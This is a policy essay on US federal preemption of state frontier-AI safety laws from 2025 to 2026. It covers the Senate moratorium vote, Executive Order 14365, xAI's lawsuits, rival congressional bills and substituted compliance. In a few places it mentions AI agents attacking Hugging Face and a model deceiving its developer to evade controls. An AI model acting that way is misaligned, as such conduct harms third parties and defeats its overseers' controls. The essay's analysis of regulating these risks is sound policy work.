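In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed to enforce it by denying states that regulated AI access to a $42 billion broadband fund, according to Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025). A later version narrowed the penalty. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, then agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and artists' likenesses.

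Seventeen Republican governors still asked the Senate to drop the moratorium. "Let states function as the laboratories of democracy they were intended to be," they wrote in a letter quoted in Insurance Journal's *Senate Debates Whether to Adopt Revised State AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Other critics objected that Congress had no comprehensive AI law of its own, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. The compromise collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

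The moratorium would have applied to far more than frontier models. Public Citizen, a consumer group, estimated that it would have blocked at least 200 state laws, including bans on deepfakes and rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). It would have saved companies money mainly by removing state rules, because it included no federal rules to replace them.

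### What an executive order can do

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of onerous ones by March 11, 2026. Commerce had not published the list by late April, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026).

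The order did not cancel any state law, because a president normally cannot do that alone. The Constitution, federal statutes and treaties take precedence over state law. Federal regulations can also preempt it, but only if Congress gave the agency power to issue them. An executive order mostly gives instructions to federal officials. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not order Texas courts to reconsider a Mexican citizen's conviction, even to comply with an international court's ruling, because Congress had not authorized it.

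Trump's order can therefore affect state laws only indirectly. In it, for example, he asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state rules. But Congress gave that agency power over communications, which probably does not cover how companies develop AI.

The order also provides for challenging state laws in court. The Department of Justice memo that set up the task force in January 2026 lists three possible grounds: the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, existing federal regulations preempt it, or it is "otherwise unlawful". The first two look weak against the frontier laws. The Supreme Court's pork ruling makes it hard to strike down a state law just because it affects business elsewhere, and no federal regulation yet covers safety frameworks or audits for frontier models.

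### xAI's lawsuits against Colorado and California

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by high-risk AI systems. xAI claimed the law compelled speech, regulated companies outside the state, was too vague, and violated the Equal Protection Clause, which limits how states may treat people differently. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*.

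The department based its argument only on equal protection. Colorado could hold a developer responsible if its system had worse results for one racial group, even if the developer did not intend it. The department said this pushed developers to discriminate by adjusting results by race. It also objected to an exemption for systems designed to increase diversity. Neither argument would help much against the frontier laws, which do not deal with discrimination.

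Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI while the case was paused, and legislators replaced the act in May, before the court ruled on the claims. HR Dive (2026) reports that xAI would have 28 days after a replacement law to seek an injunction or amend its complaint. According to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), the replacement was meant to address concerns the suit raised. Legislators had already been trying to fix the act for two years, so the suit was at most one reason they acted. Still, the federal government can pressure a state through litigation without winning a ruling.

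xAI's other lawsuit challenges a California law that makes developers publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* says the company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief there arguing that the public needs more transparency, according to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

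The California case matters more for the frontier laws, because those laws also require companies to publish information. If the appeals court decided that requiring training-data summaries was unconstitutional compelled speech, developers could make a similar argument against having to publish safety frameworks. Congress could not solve that problem with a national law, because the First Amendment also limits federal disclosure rules.

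### Bills that would override state laws

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; text quoted in The Daily Signal, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). In return, certain developers would have to address their models' risks before releasing them.

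States could still regulate what companies do after deploying a model, and generally applicable laws would remain in force. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that the clause could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The draft would have set a temporary federal ceiling. If it had taken effect in January 2027, it would have lasted until January 2030, and Illinois would have lost its first two rounds of yearly audits. In Callander and Harstad's model, the central government does best by letting states experiment and then choosing a common policy. The draft would have reversed that order by setting the federal rule first. Its time limit would have given Congress a reason to review that rule, but Congress would have had few state results to compare it with.

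More than 200 state legislators, including 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the draft's preemption of state laws, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but argued that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

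Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official, according to a release on Capitol Releases. States would generally keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, says it would override new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. Those subjects are the core of the existing frontier laws, so another state would have little room to try something different.

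In September, Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger federal bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of an unsafe model and let the company challenge that decision in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text, so it is unclear which state laws would have survived.

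Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, soon raised concerns publicly, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By late September the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

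### Bills that would let states go further

By early December, the leading bills had shifted from limiting state regulation to setting a national minimum. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without preempting stronger state laws.

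The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both rely on independent organizations to check the models.

The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The government could also limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt development, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

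| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Blocks laws on developing AI models for three years | Sponsors reworked part of it into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July | Overrides new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure | Trahan has revised it |
| Senate draft, September | Overrides state AI laws, but the extent is unknown | Talks stalled in September without a published text |
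| FRONTIER Act as revised | Stronger state laws survive | Not law; Obernolte has not formally joined it |
| MONITOR Act | Stronger state laws survive | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Stronger state laws survive | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes a federal floor more likely than it was in 2025. But sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, and a compromise with Republicans could bring preemption back.

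A federal floor lets states keep experimenting, but only with stricter rules. Illinois could require an audit that federal law does not, and officials could see what the audit adds. No state could test whether a lighter rule works just as well. Developers would also still face several sets of requirements.

### One alternative, or a common text

Congress could instead copy the vehicle waiver, which lets California write its own standards and other states adopt them unchanged. Developers would face at most two sets of rules. None of the six proposals takes this approach.

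Letting one state set an alternative to the federal rule would suit audits and incident reports better than rules on training, because a developer that trains one model for the whole country would probably follow the stricter rule everywhere. Congress would also have to choose the state in advance. If it had chosen California in 2025, Illinois could not have required audits. And if the alternative depended on a federal waiver, a new president could try to revoke the waiver, as has happened with car emissions rules.

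States could also coordinate without Congress. Insurance commissioners draft model laws and accredit one another's departments through a common association. California, New York and Illinois could set up a smaller association to maintain one definition of an incident, one reporting form and shared standards for auditors, and should find it easier to agree than all fifty states would.

A common body would be most useful if it also pooled what the states learn. Its staff could then see whether a developer had described the same event differently to two agencies, or whether one agency had missed a warning. But insurance regulators agreed most readily when refusing had consequences. Congress could put similar pressure on the states over AI by saying it would impose its own reporting form unless they agreed on one within a year.

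### How a federal rule can replace a state one

California, New York and Illinois have prepared for a federal law through substituted compliance, which Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains.

Suppose Congress requires developers to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, without overriding the state laws. Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier, would rather follow the federal rule than three state rules.

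1. Each state's agency compares the federal rule with its own. It can designate the federal rule if it is substantially equivalent or stricter.
2. Larkfield files a declaration with each state that has designated the rule, saying that it will follow the federal rule instead.
3. As long as Larkfield follows the federal rule, the state treats it as complying with the state's reporting requirement.
4. If Larkfield misses the federal deadline, it has also violated state law, and the state can seek penalties.

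California and New York let a federal standard replace only their incident reporting requirements. Larkfield would still have to publish a safety framework under their laws even if federal law required an identical one, though it could use the same document to comply with federal and state law. Illinois lets a federal standard replace its incident reporting, framework and audit requirements.

Federal guidance can qualify, just as a statute can. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI, set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. If the task force also published adequate standards for those audits, Illinois could consider accepting those standards in place of its own.

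Deciding what counts as equivalent is the hard part. The June draft of the Great American AI Act defined a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws in one respect, because it didn't require actual harm. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. One state might accept this definition because it would cover more incidents overall, while another might reject it because it omits deception. Larkfield would then have to keep reporting separately to the second state.

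Substituted compliance can also deprive a state of information. SB 53 lets California accept a federal reporting rule even if the state would not receive the reports. Doing so would save Larkfield some paperwork, but California could lose the evidence it needs to improve its law. The state could avoid this by accepting only a federal rule that entitles it to copies of the reports.

The arrangement would still work fairly well if Washington later repealed its rule. Larkfield would have no federal standard to follow, so the state requirement should apply again. By contrast, when the federal government abandoned its greenhouse gas limits for cars, California still needed a federal waiver to enforce its own.

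Morrison Foerster suggests that the states' clauses make implied preemption less likely, because they let a company follow the federal rule without breaking state law. But the clauses do not protect state laws from express preemption. If Congress bars states from regulating the subject, there is no state requirement left for the federal rule to satisfy.

### What would each arrangement save?

The earlier cost model helps compare these arrangements. It again assumes that the first law costs $2 million and that 80 percent of the work carries over to each additional one. Suppose Congress passes a law as demanding as the three states' laws.

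| Arrangement | Developer's cost | What governments could still compare |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ceiling | $2 million | Results before and after the federal rule |
| Temporary ceiling | $2 million, then up to $3.2 million | The federal rule first, and state rules after it expires |
| Federal floor | Up to $3.2 million | Federal rules and stricter state ones |
| One licensed alternative | $2.4 million | Federal rules and one other set |
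| Federal law plus a state model law, if 95 percent of the work carries over | $2.3 million | How different agencies apply similar rules |
| Federal floor with substituted compliance | Between $2 million and $3.2 million | Stricter state rules, and shared reports if states receive them |

The largest difference is $1.2 million, or 0.24 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. If only 20 percent of the work carried over, four laws would cost $6.8 million, and the added cost over a single law would still be less than 1 percent of that revenue. These figures are invented, but they suggest that duplicate paperwork is a weak reason to override laws that apply only to very large developers.

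A state rule that delays a model's release could cost far more, but so could a federal rule that causes the same delay.

### The case for national control

Testing whether a model can help with nuclear or biological weapons may require classified information. Federal agencies have staff with security clearances, and they have intelligence on what foreign governments and terrorists are trying to do. A state emergency office lacks the staff and information to judge whether a model's answer would give a weapons program something new. This is a strong reason for the federal government to run the most sensitive tests.

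Federal access to classified information is a weaker reason to stop states from requiring audits or incident reports, which often don't depend on it. Federal expertise also helps only if there is enough of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a federal testing requirement would work only as well as the staff and tools of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It also argues that, because there are about five frontier developers, government-run testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

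Developers also have a good argument for a single authority over releases. Suppose federal officials, California and Illinois all approve a model, but New York refuses. The developer must either keep the model out of New York or delay the release everywhere while changing the model, so the strictest government would often decide for the whole country. Incident reporting doesn't create this problem, because several states can receive the same report. A federal floor would not solve this problem if states could add their own approval requirements.

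Finally, only the federal government can negotiate treaties. An agreement with China to limit automated AI research, for example, would need nationwide rules, which a state could not provide. Stricter state laws would rarely conflict with the agreement, because a company that did less of the research than it allowed would still comply. A conflict is more likely over confidential information. If the United States and another country agreed to exchange confidential test results, a state law that required developers to publish them could make the exchange impossible. Congress could preempt that requirement without removing the rest of the state's law.

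### The case for state authority

States acted because Congress had not. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the 2025 moratorium had bound the states, the public might have had neither state nor federal rules when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This is a good argument against preempting state laws before a federal standard is working, but a much weaker one against a federal law that already does everything the state laws do.

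Supporters of state authority also worry about capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the officials who regulate them. A federal ceiling lets developers concentrate their lobbying on one law, and a weak result would apply everywhere. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the Senate's September bill on hold. Anthropic reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. But it also wanted to require public disclosures about risks, so the episode is mixed evidence of a company trying to weaken regulation.

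Technology companies also influence state laws. Amazon reportedly wrote Virginia's privacy bill, and technology companies helped narrow SB 53. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI is asking Congress for mandatory national requirements while supporting some state legislation. Keeping state authority gives companies more places to lobby, but it also lets opponents of a weak federal law push for stronger state laws if they lose in Congress.

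The strongest argument for state authority is that Congress will make mistakes. The definitions of a critical safety incident are a good example. The federal draft of June 2026 did not require actual harm, so it might have covered the attack on Hugging Face a month later, which California officials said their own law did not cover. But the draft left out deception, which was part of that attack.

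With a federal floor, states could have added deception to the federal definition, giving the country both protections. With a ceiling, they would have had to wait for Congress, which has not passed a general privacy law despite years of trying. A ceiling would be less risky if Congress let an agency update the definition after each serious incident. Someone would still have to notice what the agency had missed and persuade it to act, and a state with its own reports would be well placed to do so.
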